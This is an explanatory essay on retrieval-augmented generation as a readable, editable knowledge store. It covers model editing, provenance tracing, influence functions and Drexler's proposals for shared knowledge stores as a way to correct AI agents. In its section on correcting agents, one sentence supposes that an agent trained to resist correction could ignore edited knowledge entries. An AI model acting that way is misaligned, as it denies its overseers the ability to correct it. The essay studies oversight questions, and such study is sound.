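# Retrieval-augmented generation as an inspectable knowledge interface

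## How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model that receives, along with each question, passages from a collection of documents kept outside the model. This collection, called the store, might hold a company's manuals, a country's statutes or a large part of the web. A search component called the retriever selects passages from the store and passes them to the language model, called the generator, which writes the answer. The name dates from 2020. Many engineers chose the design because it lets a model answer from documents that it never saw in training. It also appeals to people who care about oversight of AI, because a person can read and correct a document but can't do either with the numbers inside a neural network. Whether people can do both in a working system depends on its parts and how they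 fit together.

### Knowledge held in the weights

A language model is a network of numerical weights, or parameters, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A trained model answers many factual questions without consulting a document, so its weights must store the facts in some form, though not as a list. Researchers call this parametric knowledge.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, measured how much factual knowledge a language model can store in its parameters. They took T5, a family of Google language models, trained each model further on questions and answers, and then tested it without letting it look anything up. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, the smallest model (220 million parameters) scored 29.1% and the largest (11 billion) scored 50.1%. They conclude that the model spreads its knowledge over the parameters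 "in an inexplicable way" and makes up realistic answers when it is unsure. They also note that the training method does not guarantee that the model learns any particular fact, and offers no direct way to update or remove a fact afterwards.

Finding out what a model has stored in its weights still mostly means questioning it. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set out to make what OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had learned browsable. They prompted the model repeatedly, using its answers to find new things to ask about, and collected 100 million short statements at a cost of $14,000. These statements record the model's answers and are not a direct reading of its weights. A fixed list of test questions costs less, but according to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), it cannot reveal knowledge that the questions do not cover.

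Changing the weights is harder still. Full retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed model editing, which alters a small set of weights to replace one fact. The usual method finds the word in the question and the layer of the network where a change best pushes the output towards the new answer, then makes the change there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine such methods in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* In one example, the model has learned that the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux is French, and the edit is meant to make it English. After the edit, the model answers "English" both to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". All nine methods collapsed on negated questions like this, on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues think the edit probably ties a name to a word without taking account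 of the sentence's meaning. *ALOE* (2026) lists other known failures. An edit can disturb other facts about the same person, and it often doesn't update the facts that follow from the new one.

Retrieval-augmented generation leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives the model facts as text. This helps even when the model was trained on the same text. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small open models whose training data is public, larger models recalled more on their own, but every model became much more accurate when given a passage from its training data that contained the answer.

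### From documents to a cited answer

Suppose a public library sets up a question-answering service. Its store holds three documents:

- D1: "From January 2026 books may be borrowed for 21 days"
- D2: "Loan period 14 days, rules of 2019"
- D3: "The library is open from 9 to 17"

A visitor asks, "How long can I keep a book?" The correct answer is 21 days, but the generator learned "14 days" in training, when the old rule was in force.

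Before the visitor arrives, a program splits the documents into passages, the short pieces that the retriever will search and return. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of words and lets neighbouring passages overlap a little. This is fast but ignores meaning. A cut in the middle of D1 could leave the date in one passage and the 21 days in another, so that neither passage alone would show when the rule took effect. Some newer methods use a language model to look for places where the subject changes. In the library, each document is a single sentence, so each becomes one passage.

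The program then builds an index so that it can search the whole store quickly. An index for lexical search records which words occur in which passages. A dense retriever instead uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers also known as an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Designers sometimes enrich the index. One method, Doc2query, generates questions that a document might answer and attaches them to it, since people search with questions and documents mostly contain statements. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in their review, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, that designers make all these choices before anyone has asked a question, when nobody can tell whether the choices are right.

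When a question comes in, the retriever compares it with the index and returns the few best matches. Lexical search is good at finding names, product codes and other rare words, but it misses paraphrases. For example, the visitor's question shares only the word "book" with D1 and no words with D2. Dense retrieval handles paraphrases better but is weaker on exact matches, so many systems run both and merge the rankings.

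Some systems therefore rework the question before they search. In one technique, a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches with it, because an answer looks more like the wanted passage than a question does. In the library, this could backfire. A model that learned "14 days" may well draft "You can keep a book for 14 days", which resembles the outdated D2 at least as much as D1. Tang and colleagues identify the general risk that the retriever will match generated text whether or not the store supports it. Parametric knowledge can thus affect an answer before the generator receives any passages.

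The first search has to cover the whole store quickly, so designers tune it to miss as little as possible and accept some irrelevant results. A slower model, the reranker, then puts the candidates in a better order. It should push D3, the opening hours, to the bottom. D1 and D2 are harder to rank because both answer the question and only their dates distinguish them. At this stage some systems also cut sentences from the passages or replace the passages with summaries. The generator then reads text that differs from what is in the store, and a person who looks only at the store will not see the difference.

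Ordinary software then assembles the prompt by joining the question, the labelled passages and an instruction, such as to answer from the passages and name the ones used. All the text that the generator receives for this answer is its context. Models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long context, which is one reason to rerank and trim the passages.

The generator writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each token on the prompt and the answer so far. The pipeline doesn't change the generator's weights, so it can still draw on what it learned in training and answer "14 days" even with D1 in the context.

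The last step is citing the source. The service might reply, "You can keep a book for 21 days (D1)", with a link from the label to the document. In the simplest design, the model generates the label "D1" by the same process as the rest of the reply.

### The 2020 paper and its formula

The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system retrieved passages from the English Wikipedia of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. It combined a dense retriever with BART, a generator with 400 million parameters, which is small by present standards. Several earlier systems had copied answers out of retrieved documents, but this one composed its answers freely, so it could also use passages that held clues without stating the answer.

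Their system is a probability model:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

In this formula, x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a passage. p(z|x) is the probability that the retriever assigns to passage z for this question, with higher values for better matches. p(y|x,z) is the probability that the generator would write y given the question and that one passage, and it is a product with one factor for each token of the answer. Σ_z means "add up over the passages", and the total, p(y|x), is the probability that the whole system assigns to answer y. The full sum covers every passage in the store, but Lewis and colleagues added up only the top few, five or ten in training, because the rest contribute almost nothing.

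Some invented numbers for the library show how it behaves.

| Passage z | p(z\|x) | p("21 days"\|x,z) | p("14 days"\|x,z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 (new rule) | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| D2 (old rule) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| D3 (opening hours) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For "21 days" the sum is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.565, and for "14 days" it is 0.03 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.38. The correct answer is therefore more probable, and the terms of each sum show how much each document contributed. Nearly all the probability of "21 days" comes through D1. About a fifth of the probability of "14 days" comes through D3, even though D3 gives only the opening hours and has nothing to do with loans, because the generator relies on its training when the document doesn't contain the answer.

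The formula also explains how the system could learn to search. Lewis and colleagues trained it on questions and correct answers, without specifying which passages to fetch. If a passage makes the correct answer more likely, training can raise the answer's total probability by raising p(z|x) for that passage. Training adjusted the generator and the part of the retriever that encodes questions, but left the passage vectors fixed.

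A second version, RAG-Token, computes the sum separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages. When it generated a quiz clue about Hemingway, the passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* had most of the weight at the start of the title. The weights evened out after the title's first token. BART could also complete the title without any passages, so it seems that the passage helped the model start the title and the model completed it from what it had learned in training.

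Today's systems rarely compute this sum. According to Tang and colleagues, the default is to paste all the passages into the prompt of a general-purpose model with unchanged weights. This works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt, including one available only over the internet. It also lets the generator compare the dates of D1 and D2, which the 2020 system could not do because it read each passage separately. However, a model with all three passages in its context gives only one probability for "21 days", without the separate term for each passage shown in the table.

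### What its authors claimed

The 2020 system scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The best closed-book model in the comparison, a T5 with 11 billion parameters, scored 36.6%. Human judges who compared quiz clues from RAG and from BART alone found RAG more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART more factual in 7.1%.

Lewis and colleagues also claimed that people can read and edit the system's memory. Because the memory consists of raw text, they wrote, it is "human-readable, lending a form of interpretability to our model". It is also "human-writable", so people can update what the system draws on by editing the document index. They tested the second claim by swapping one index for another, but based the first only on the memory being text. Reading the memory doesn't necessarily show how the system arrived at an answer. On Natural Questions, the system was right 11.8%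 of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy answers from passages, and it is one for accuracy, but a reader who checked those passages for the source of the answer would not have found it.

Lewis and colleagues claimed only "a form of" interpretability, and they warned that Wikipedia, or any other external source, will probably never be entirely factual. A later survey, *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026), makes the stronger claim that retrieval lets users trace generated content back to specific source documents.

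### Use in 2026

RAG is now the "default way" to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters do not hold, such as a client's files or yesterday's news, according to Tang and colleagues. In some newer systems, the model itself plans the searches. Google Search is probably the largest publicly visible deployment of RAG. Google explains in its guide for website owners that AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and AI Mode, a separate AI search feature, use RAG to fetch pages from the Search index and link to pages that support the response. Google counts more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The library's staff could read their whole store in a few seconds and correct D2 in a few more, but Google's index of the public web is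 far too large for anyone to read through, and most of its pages belong to other people.

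## What it means for a system's knowledge to be inspectable

The readable, editable memory that Lewis and colleagues described is only part of what makes a system's knowledge inspectable. For instance, a library's staff can read every word in their document store while its question-answering service still answers from what the generator learned in training.

### Seven conditions and their tests

"Inspectable" covers at least seven conditions, and each needs its own test.

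1. People can read the store. Test: give an outsider a question and see whether they can find every document that bears on it.
2. A record shows which passages reached the generator. Test: pick an old answer and rebuild, from the record alone, the exact text that the generator received.
3. Someone can explain why the retriever chose those passages. Test: use the explanation to predict what a reworded question will return, then run the search.
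4. The answer depends on the passages. Test: remove or alter a passage, ask again, and see whether the answer changes.
5. The citations report that dependence. Test: compare the passages that the answer cites with the ones whose removal changes it.
6. Editing the store changes the answers accordingly. Test: edit a document, then ask the questions that the edit should affect and a sample of those that it should not.
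7. Someone is able to check the answers, and does. Test: plant some errors and count how many people catch, and how long it takes them.

Most of these properties hold to a degree. A system might rely on retrieved passages for nine questions in ten and on its parametric knowledge for the tenth, but a user can't tell from that average which kind of answer they are reading.

### The argument for an auditable, replaceable component

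People who value RAG for oversight want to conclude that the system's knowledge is an auditable, replaceable component. The case for "auditable" starts from the record, which contains the text the generator received. If the answer depends on that text, a reader can examine the text to see what produced the answer. Accurate citations reduce what the reader has to check from the whole context to a passage or two. A readable store and an explanation of the search let the reader find out what the retriever missed, and why. These checks reveal errors if somebody does them.

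The system's knowledge is replaceable if its answers depend on the passages and change when someone edits them. The staff can then correct the service by correcting a document, or give it new knowledge by replacing the whole store, without changing the weights.

Auditing and editing both require the generator's answer to depend on the retrieved text. If the generator answers from parametric knowledge instead, the auditor and the editor are both working on a text that had no part in the answer.

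An auditor can check a single, simple answer without knowing whether it depended on the retrieved document. A visitor who wants to know whether a book is due in 21 days can just compare the answer with D1. Dependence matters when answers are harder to check. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a plain comparison may miss a mistake. Dependence also matters for all the answers that nobody checks. If 50 checked answers agreed with the documents only because the model had learned the same facts in training, they are weak evidence of how it will answer after the documents change.

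A system could meet all seven conditions for inspectability and still have a store full of errors, though people would at least be able to find and fix them.

### What a retrieval log settles

*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to oversee AI systems while they run, describes retrieval logging as a record of the documents retrieved, the content passed to the model and the citations the model produced. Such a log meets the second condition because ordinary software assembles the prompt and can save a copy. If the store is open to readers, the first condition is also met, at least when the store is small enough to read.

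Even so, the log has to hold the text as it stood after any trimming or summarizing, and it has to keep either the words themselves or a fixed version of the document. If the staff overwrite D2 next week, a log that holds only the label "D2" will point to words that the generator never received. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) lists evidence that nobody can later reconstruct as one way retrieval fails to support a claim. Someone could also alter the log. *Beyond Training* compares four vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, and reports that none offers cryptographic provenance for the collections its systems search.

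The remaining five conditions are empirical claims about the retriever, the generator and the people involved. A log alone cannot establish them, because the retriever's scores do not explain why it selected a passage, and the citations the model writes may not match the passages it used.

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue against the view, held by some engineers, that logs are enough. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up as papers. It reported improved training efficiency for a method that used 23% more computation. The logs recorded which code had run, but evaluators still spent hours working out how the result had led to the claim. Rasheed and colleagues therefore call a research system auditable only if reviewers can verify a claim with far less effort than it took to generate. This standard is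 too strict for short answers, since a model writes "21 days" in a second and no person can check it faster. It is fairer to compare the time needed to check such an answer with the time a person would need to find it without the system.

### How the conditions come apart

Suppose the library's retriever finds D1 and the service still answers "14 days". A reader with the complete log can see that the answer contradicts the new rule, but still can't tell whether "14 days" came from D2 or from training. Deleting D2 fixes the error only if D2 was the source.

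Or suppose the service answers "21 days (D3)". The answer is right and may well depend on D1, but a visitor who follows the citation will find the opening hours.

In a third case, the service's answer, "21 days (D1)", looks correct, but the generator had already learned the new rule in training and attached D1 afterwards. Wallat and colleagues make the same point with a question about the capital of Germany. The answer "Berlin" and its citation look identical whether the model took the fact from the document or found a document that agreed with its answer. If the library changes the limit to 28 days and updates D1, a service that was using D1 will probably give the new limit, while one that wasn't may still answer "21 days".

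It is useful to distinguish seven descriptions of a source. In one version of the earlier example, with the answer "21 days (D3)", the retriever returned all three documents and a date filter then dropped D2.

| Description | D1 (new rule) | D2 (old rule) | D3 (opening hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available: in the store | yes | yes | yes |
| Retrieved: returned by the search | yes | yes | yes |
| Read: in the generator's context | yes | no | yes |
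| Used: helped cause the answer | yes | no | no |
| Cited: named in the answer | no | no | yes |
| Supporting: states or implies "21 days" | yes | no | no |
| True: correct today | yes | no | yes |

The first four form a chain, since a passage can't influence the answer through the context unless the system has retrieved it and put it there. Citation is outside the chain, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or a document that doesn't exist. A record of the pipeline also doesn't establish whether a passage supports a claim or is true, since support depends on how the passage relates to the claim and truth depends on how it relates to the world.

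Finding out what the model used takes an experiment, such as removing a document and asking again. This test can miss duplicated sources. If the store held two copies of D1, removing either copy would not change the answer, even though the answer came from them. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) instead accepts a set of sentences as the source of an answer if those sentences alone reproduce it, and calls the set minimal if removing any sentence changes the answer. If the model gives the same answer with no sentences, it did not need the documents.

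Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, asked a small model with three billion parameters whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered yes and cited the two right documents out of ten. When they removed the documents one at a time, one of the two cited documents fell below their threshold for influence, and seven uncited ones did not. However, the influence score, which runs from 0 to 1, mostly measures how many words of the answer change. It averaged 0.97, so even the lowest-scoring document must have reached about 0.65. Removing almost any document made this model reword its answer, so the scores are weak evidence of where the claim came from. A better test would count only changes in the claim itself.

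In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, changed one assertion in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. One set of instructions required models to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. Under these instructions, seven large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, switched on average in 20% to 25% of cases on TriviaQA, depending on where in the passage the altered words were. When the instructions let models override the documents with their own knowledge, the range was 8% to 13%. Four smaller models trained to search switched in 44% to 52% of cases under the first set of instructions.

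Resisting a false passage is good for accuracy, but a librarian who corrects an outdated rule needs the model to use the written rule instead of the answer it remembers, which these models mostly didn't do. A rule with a date on it, from the library's own files, may well change a model's answer more often than a planted falsehood does, so the rates don't carry over directly. They show that giving a strong model a passage and telling it to trust that passage doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Whenever a model did switch, its answer was false even though its source supported it.

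### Inspecting the training data or the weights instead

The main alternative to retrieving facts from a separate store is to leave them in the model's weights and inspect the weights or the training text. If that worked well, a separate store would add little to oversight.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the entire training data of the open OLMo models, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, for word sequences that also occur in a model's response. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically, so the tool can look up matches quickly without scanning the text. It keeps the matches with the longest and rarest wording and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing a response takes about 4.5 seconds on average. When OLMo wrote a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World Fair, a user could open a training document with the same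 words and follow it to the original web page.

OLMoTrace's display resembles a RAG answer with its sources, but the search happens after the model has finished writing. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it. The tool does establish that certain words were in the training data, but it needs access to all of that data, which many developers keep private, and it finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found OLMoTrace ineffective on code excerpts longer than 15 tokens, because renaming a variable breaks the match.

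Influence functions aim at causes. They estimate how a model's output would change if training had left out a given example. The score of a training text z for an output z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L lists how the loss changes with each weight. H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights, and its inverse corrects for that curvature. The score is high when learning from z moves the weights in a direction that also makes z′ more likely. Nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

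Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied an influence method to a model with eight billion parameters and its 160 billion training tokens. They compared it with BM25, a standard form of lexical search. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that affect the model's predictions. One more training step on the influence method's top passages raised the probability of the correct answer about 2.5 times as much as a step on BM25's. The two kinds of passage can differ greatly. For the correct answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the passage ranked most influential was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The difference between the two kinds of passage narrowed as models grew.

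*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study two years later, reached a similar result on smaller models. The researchers looked at the ten most influential sentences for each fact in a model trained on Wikipedia. Only 19% of these sentences named both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% named just one. They also trained the model again without the sentences that mention both halves of any fact it had learned, and without many that mention only one. The original model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported. The new one lost 261 of these, so about three in five survived, perhaps partly because the filter missed some wordings. Deleting a document from a RAG store guarantees that it can't reach the context again, but a generator that also learned the document's facts in training may retain them.

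Reading the weights directly has a different weakness. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a piece of information in a model's internal activity. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Their model, Steerling-8B, splits the score of each possible output token into an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. This shows how much the output depends on concepts, with more precision than any retrieval log offers, but a reader can't look up and check a concept as they could a document. To connect an answer to its training data, Steerling-8B searches for similar text, which Madsen and colleagues call "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal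 account".

RAG has a practical advantage over all of these methods because researchers can test what a retrieved passage contributed by running the model again without it. To learn for certain what a training document contributed, they would have to retrain the model without that document. Testing ten passages takes eleven runs, one with all the passages and one with each passage removed. Even this can be too much at scale. Faizan and Alharthi skipped the removal test on their full set of 7,405 questions because it would have increased the evaluation's computation about tenfold.

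## Shared knowledge stores in proposals for AI built from separate services

The library's store serves one question-answering service, so correcting D2 helps only the people who use that service. A more ambitious idea would have many AI systems keep most of their factual knowledge in a shared store, where one correction would reach them all. Eric Drexler developed this idea at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starting from a proposal about how to organize advanced AI.

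### Many services in place of one agent

Much of the early writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, pictured a single agent that pursues goals in the world and improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services, in which general intelligence belongs to a large collection of systems, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text or proposing a design. Some services develop new services, so the collection can keep taking on new tasks without any one system doing everything. Developers can test the parts separately, monitor what passes between them, and have independent systems criticize each other's output. Drexler expected such services to make dangerous AI agents easier to build, and didn't present the model as a cure for the dangers of agents.

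The model divides knowledge the same way it divides labour. People learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because neither subject depends much on the other, and Drexler expected AI systems to do the same. To find the right service for each task, he suggested representing tasks and services as vectors and choosing the service whose vector is nearest the task's, much as a dense retriever chooses passages.

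Drexler assumed that neural networks might stay opaque, so he looked for ways to control what goes into and out of them. One is to withhold information. A system can't pass on a fact that is missing from everything it receives, in training and in use, if it also can't infer that fact. Developers can also watch which services a system calls. A food-production planner would normally call services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service for synthesizing neurotoxins should set off a warning. A retrieval log lets developers check in the same way which documents a system retrieves.

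The most important control for shared stores is to supply an ability from outside the system. Drexler claimed that a system trained with access to an efficient external resource, and under enough pressure to economize, "will not itself develop equivalent capabilities". It would then have to use that resource, and people can see when it does.

Language models have since made it harder to divide knowledge among systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his review of the 2019 report, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems, but language models showed that one general technology could translate, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought the services model fitted reality well, since developers adapt general models to particular jobs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* treats the change as more important, because a large enough model can transfer its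 knowledge efficiently to almost any task. This makes it harder to control systems by withholding information. If a model has learned from much of the web, every service that developers build on it starts with that knowledge, including its mistakes.

### A medium for machines to write in

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) argued that the language models of the time could learn from text but couldn't write reliable contributions to it, so their knowledge did not accumulate as human knowledge does in books. He proposed that machines write knowledge down in a medium of their own, quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs). His full report, *QNRs* (2021), describes them as an upgrade of "words to embeddings and syntax to graphs".

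A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. In a QNR the nodes carry embeddings, and the links may carry labels or embeddings too. In symbols, a simple entry is

G = (V, E, x)

where V is the set of nodes, E is the set of links, and x gives each node a vector. The library's D1 might become a node for the loan, linked to nodes for books, for 21 days and for January 2026. The vector on the "books" node could record that the rule covers atlases but not manuscripts, which the English sentence leaves out. Nobody would design these entries by hand. Networks would learn to write them, for instance by training to translate text into QNRs and back.

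Drexler argues that QNRs can express more than any natural language. A vector can stand for any word, and also for things that words capture badly, such as a particular face. A graph can represent the syntax of any sentence, and also structures that no sentence has. This follows from the definitions, but it doesn't show that a network would learn to use the added expressive capacity well. Drexler accepts that the practical claim needs a longer argument.

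Machines could also compare and combine entries. Traditional symbolic logic needs symbols that match exactly, while a system working with vectors could match nodes that are only similar. It could also merge two partial accounts of the same thing and mark entries that contradict each other. In the library, such a system could detect that D1 and D2 give different loan periods and write a new entry recording that one rule replaced the other. The store would then contain conclusions from machines as well as documents written by people.

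Drexler sees no sharp line between QNRs and existing combinations of vectors and graphs, and says that QNRs are arguably in use already. *QNR Prospects* (2022), a review of the proposal, explains them through a list of features, and its author admits to "very much pushing the limits of my understanding". Because QNRs are so loosely defined, many systems could count as fulfilling Drexler's forecast that future AI will probably use them, which makes the forecast hard to test.

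Drexler's later essay *Large Knowledge Models* (March 2025) describes a similar store under that name. It says such a model would give an AI system "high-quality, latent-space RAG", where latent space consists of learned vectors that don't depend on any one language. Retrieval in latent space would remove the text that both the generator and a person can read in ordinary RAG.

### The argument for correcting agents through the store

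In 2022 Drexler connected QNRs to AI safety in a post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*. He argued that external stores should make AI systems more corrigible, which means that they don't interfere with people's attempts to correct them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A network's weights are a poor place to keep detailed facts.
2. A store can keep those facts as separate entries, which people can find and edit.
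3. If many agents rely on the store, an edit changes how they all act, without anyone altering their rewards or their experience.
4. People can therefore correct these agents more easily than agents that learned everything for themselves.

There is good evidence that model weights are a poor place to store facts. Drexler gives the example of large language models that had memorized the first 824 digits of pi. He found it implausible that adjusting a trillion parameters is the best way to store the 824th. Gaps in what models recall and failures of model editing also support this view. However, weights still contain a great many facts.

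The premise about editing holds only if, as Drexler says, the entries are "(more or less) separable". D1 looks separable. But if machines keep adding their own conclusions, the store will also contain entries that follow from D1, such as a schedule that sends reminders on day 19. Someone who changes 21 days to 28 will have to find and update those entries too, or the store will be inconsistent. The graph would help if its links recorded which entries came from which.

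Developers usually correct an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, by changing the rewards or practice tasks and training it again. Editing an entry in a shared knowledge store is quicker, and the agent doesn't have to make the mistake first. But the edit works only if the agent consults the entry when it matters and acts on what it finds. The large models that Zhou and colleagues tested mostly kept their own answers when a passage contradicted them.

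Correcting an agent's beliefs is also different from correcting its goals. The post suggests that stores could include models of human law, ethics and preferences, which agents would consult when choosing actions. An edit could then change what an agent believes people want, but the agent would still need a reason to act on that belief, which the store can't supply. If training has produced an agent that resists correction, it could disregard the edited entry.

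#### Copies in the weights

According to a footnote to the post, a system "can 'rely on a store' without constantly consulting it". Developers can distil the store, which means training a network on its contents so that the network can answer common questions alone. This saves time, but later edits to the store don't change the network's answers. Suppose a developer distils the library's store on Monday and the staff change the loan period from 21 to 28 days on Tuesday. The network will keep answering "21 days" until the developer trains it again. The retrieval log won't help to find the fault, because the network answered without retrieving anything.

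#### Entries that people can't read

Drexler also concedes that QNRs could be opaque. He expects the graph structure to favour entries with distinct, recognizable meanings, and people could read a "lossy" translation of entries that stay close to ordinary language. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but could not understand most of it.

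The proposal's two aims conflict even when the translation is good. QNRs improve on text by recording information that text can't, and a translation into text is most likely to lose that information. The library's entry might be translated as "Books may be borrowed for 21 days", without the exception for manuscripts. A librarian who changed the number and translated the sentence back could then delete the exception without knowing it existed. A plain-text store can hold less of this detail, but the staff can read and edit the exact words that the retriever returns.

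### Whether the opaque knowledge would move elsewhere

A commenter under *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* doubted that a readable store would make the whole system more readable, citing what they called "conservation of computation". An unconstrained learning algorithm would probably represent the world in ways that people can't easily follow. If engineers make it write its knowledge as simple graphs of understandable pieces and it performs as well as before, the commenter argued, the most likely explanation is that the obscure processing continues in whatever part of the system is still unconstrained. Preventing this means working against the learning algorithm, which gets harder as the algorithm grows more powerful. The commenter thought QNRs could still give people a rough picture of what an AI knows, though not detailed guarantees.

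Drexler agreed that the distribution of computation, information and capacity affects where a system keeps its knowledge. He rejected the picture of one powerful learner. An AI that learns to drive doesn't gain a deep knowledge of quantum physics, and designers can give each agent enough capacity for its own task, but not vastly more, and let it send hard problems to other services. Drexler accepted that agents would need opaque networks to act skilfully and converse fluently, but he thought this local knowledge would complement the shared store rather than replace it.

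A simple cost comparison helps to separate the two positions. Suppose an agent needs a fact n times, each lookup costs r, and keeping the fact in the weights costs w, because it takes up capacity that the agent could use for something else. Training that counts both costs will favour the weights when

n × r > w

If a lookup uses 1 unit of resources and space in the weights uses 1,000, a fact that the agent needs 10 times will stay in the store, and one that it needs 10,000 times will move into the weights. This matches Drexler's expectation that networks will hold common sense and heavily used skills while stores hold the detail. It also makes correction harder, because the most heavily used facts, where a mistake would affect the most answers, are the most likely to end up in the weights, where an editor can't reach them.

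The comparison also shows that the reply holds only if designers make capacity scarce and give the agent the store during training. Most current RAG systems don't meet the second condition, because their general-purpose generators learned facts from text before anyone attached a store. Drexler's post cites an encouraging DeepMind result in which a model that retrieved from a large body of text performed comparably to GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth of the parameters. This suggests that a store can replace some capacity in the weights, but not that the smaller model left out the facts in the store. Other researchers have since trained models specifically to keep facts outside their weights.

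The objection is harder to answer for knowledge that doesn't fit into entries. To use D1 and D2 together, the generator has to understand that a newer rule normally replaces an older one, that "books" probably includes atlases, and that a visitor who asks about "keeping" a book wants to borrow it. The staff could write some of this down, but the generator would need more unwritten knowledge to apply the new entry. Limiting each agent's capacity reduces how much it can hold, but something still has to interpret the entries. A shared store can make many specific facts inspectable, but the judgement needed to apply them stays in the network.

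### Stores built for common use

Several projects have pursued a shared knowledge store that people can read. Meta AI (2022) released Sphere, a collection of 134 million web documents split into 906 million 100-token passages, about 43 times as many passages as Lewis and colleagues used. Meta's researchers objected that AI systems usually relied on commercial search engines, where "we don't know what we can't see". A search engine might rank an important page too low, and nobody outside the company could find out why. With Sphere, researchers could search the entire collection for what their retriever had missed. Systems using Sphere beat the previous best results on two tasks in a benchmark of knowledge-intensive questions.

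All of Sphere's text is accessible, but it contains about 90 billion tokens, which would take a person reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, about 570 years to read. The dense index was also too large for a typical single server, so Meta AI had to write software to spread it over several machines. The researchers acknowledged that parts of the web are full of misinformation and left the assessment of documents for later work. They built Sphere from a snapshot of the web, so later corrections to the original pages would not reach it. They also released it for others to use, and one team could fix its own copy without changing anyone else's, so Sphere was a common starting point more than a shared store in Drexler's sense.

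*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with curation. The proposal came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers and looks back to Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic. It calls for something like a public utility for knowledge that people can examine and verify. Each formal statement would come with its source and the context in which it applies, since most statements aren't true everywhere. For instance, a drug may increase a gene's activity in one setting and reduce it in another.

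This is close to Drexler's goal of a common body of knowledge, but it puts human verification first. It also shows how hard it is to make knowledge explicit. Chaudhri and colleagues credit some of the earlier successes to a few exceptionally gifted people, and want repeatable methods that a larger community can use. Ordinary words are still hard to capture in formal theories. For example, "contains" has different senses in "a bottle contains wine" and "wine contains alcohol". Embeddings can represent such differences by giving a word a different vector in each context. This favours Drexler's approach, though a person can't check a vector as easily as a written definition.

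Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, is already a large shared store. Chaudhri and colleagues note that it mainly records relationships between real-world things, such as people and places, and they want a more expressive language. In 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association behind much of Wikidata's development, launched the Wikidata Embedding Project to let AI systems search the database by meaning. The systems use vectors to find entries, which remain statements that people can read and change. The vectors are a second copy that also needs maintenance, since a search index of this kind can lag behind an edit until someone recomputes the vector.

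### One correction or one error for every user

Sharing a knowledge store changes how errors are distributed across services. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 services need the same fact, and any store has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If each service has its own store and the errors are independent, about five services will be wrong on average. If they all use one store, the average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that none are wrong and a 5% chance that all 100 are.

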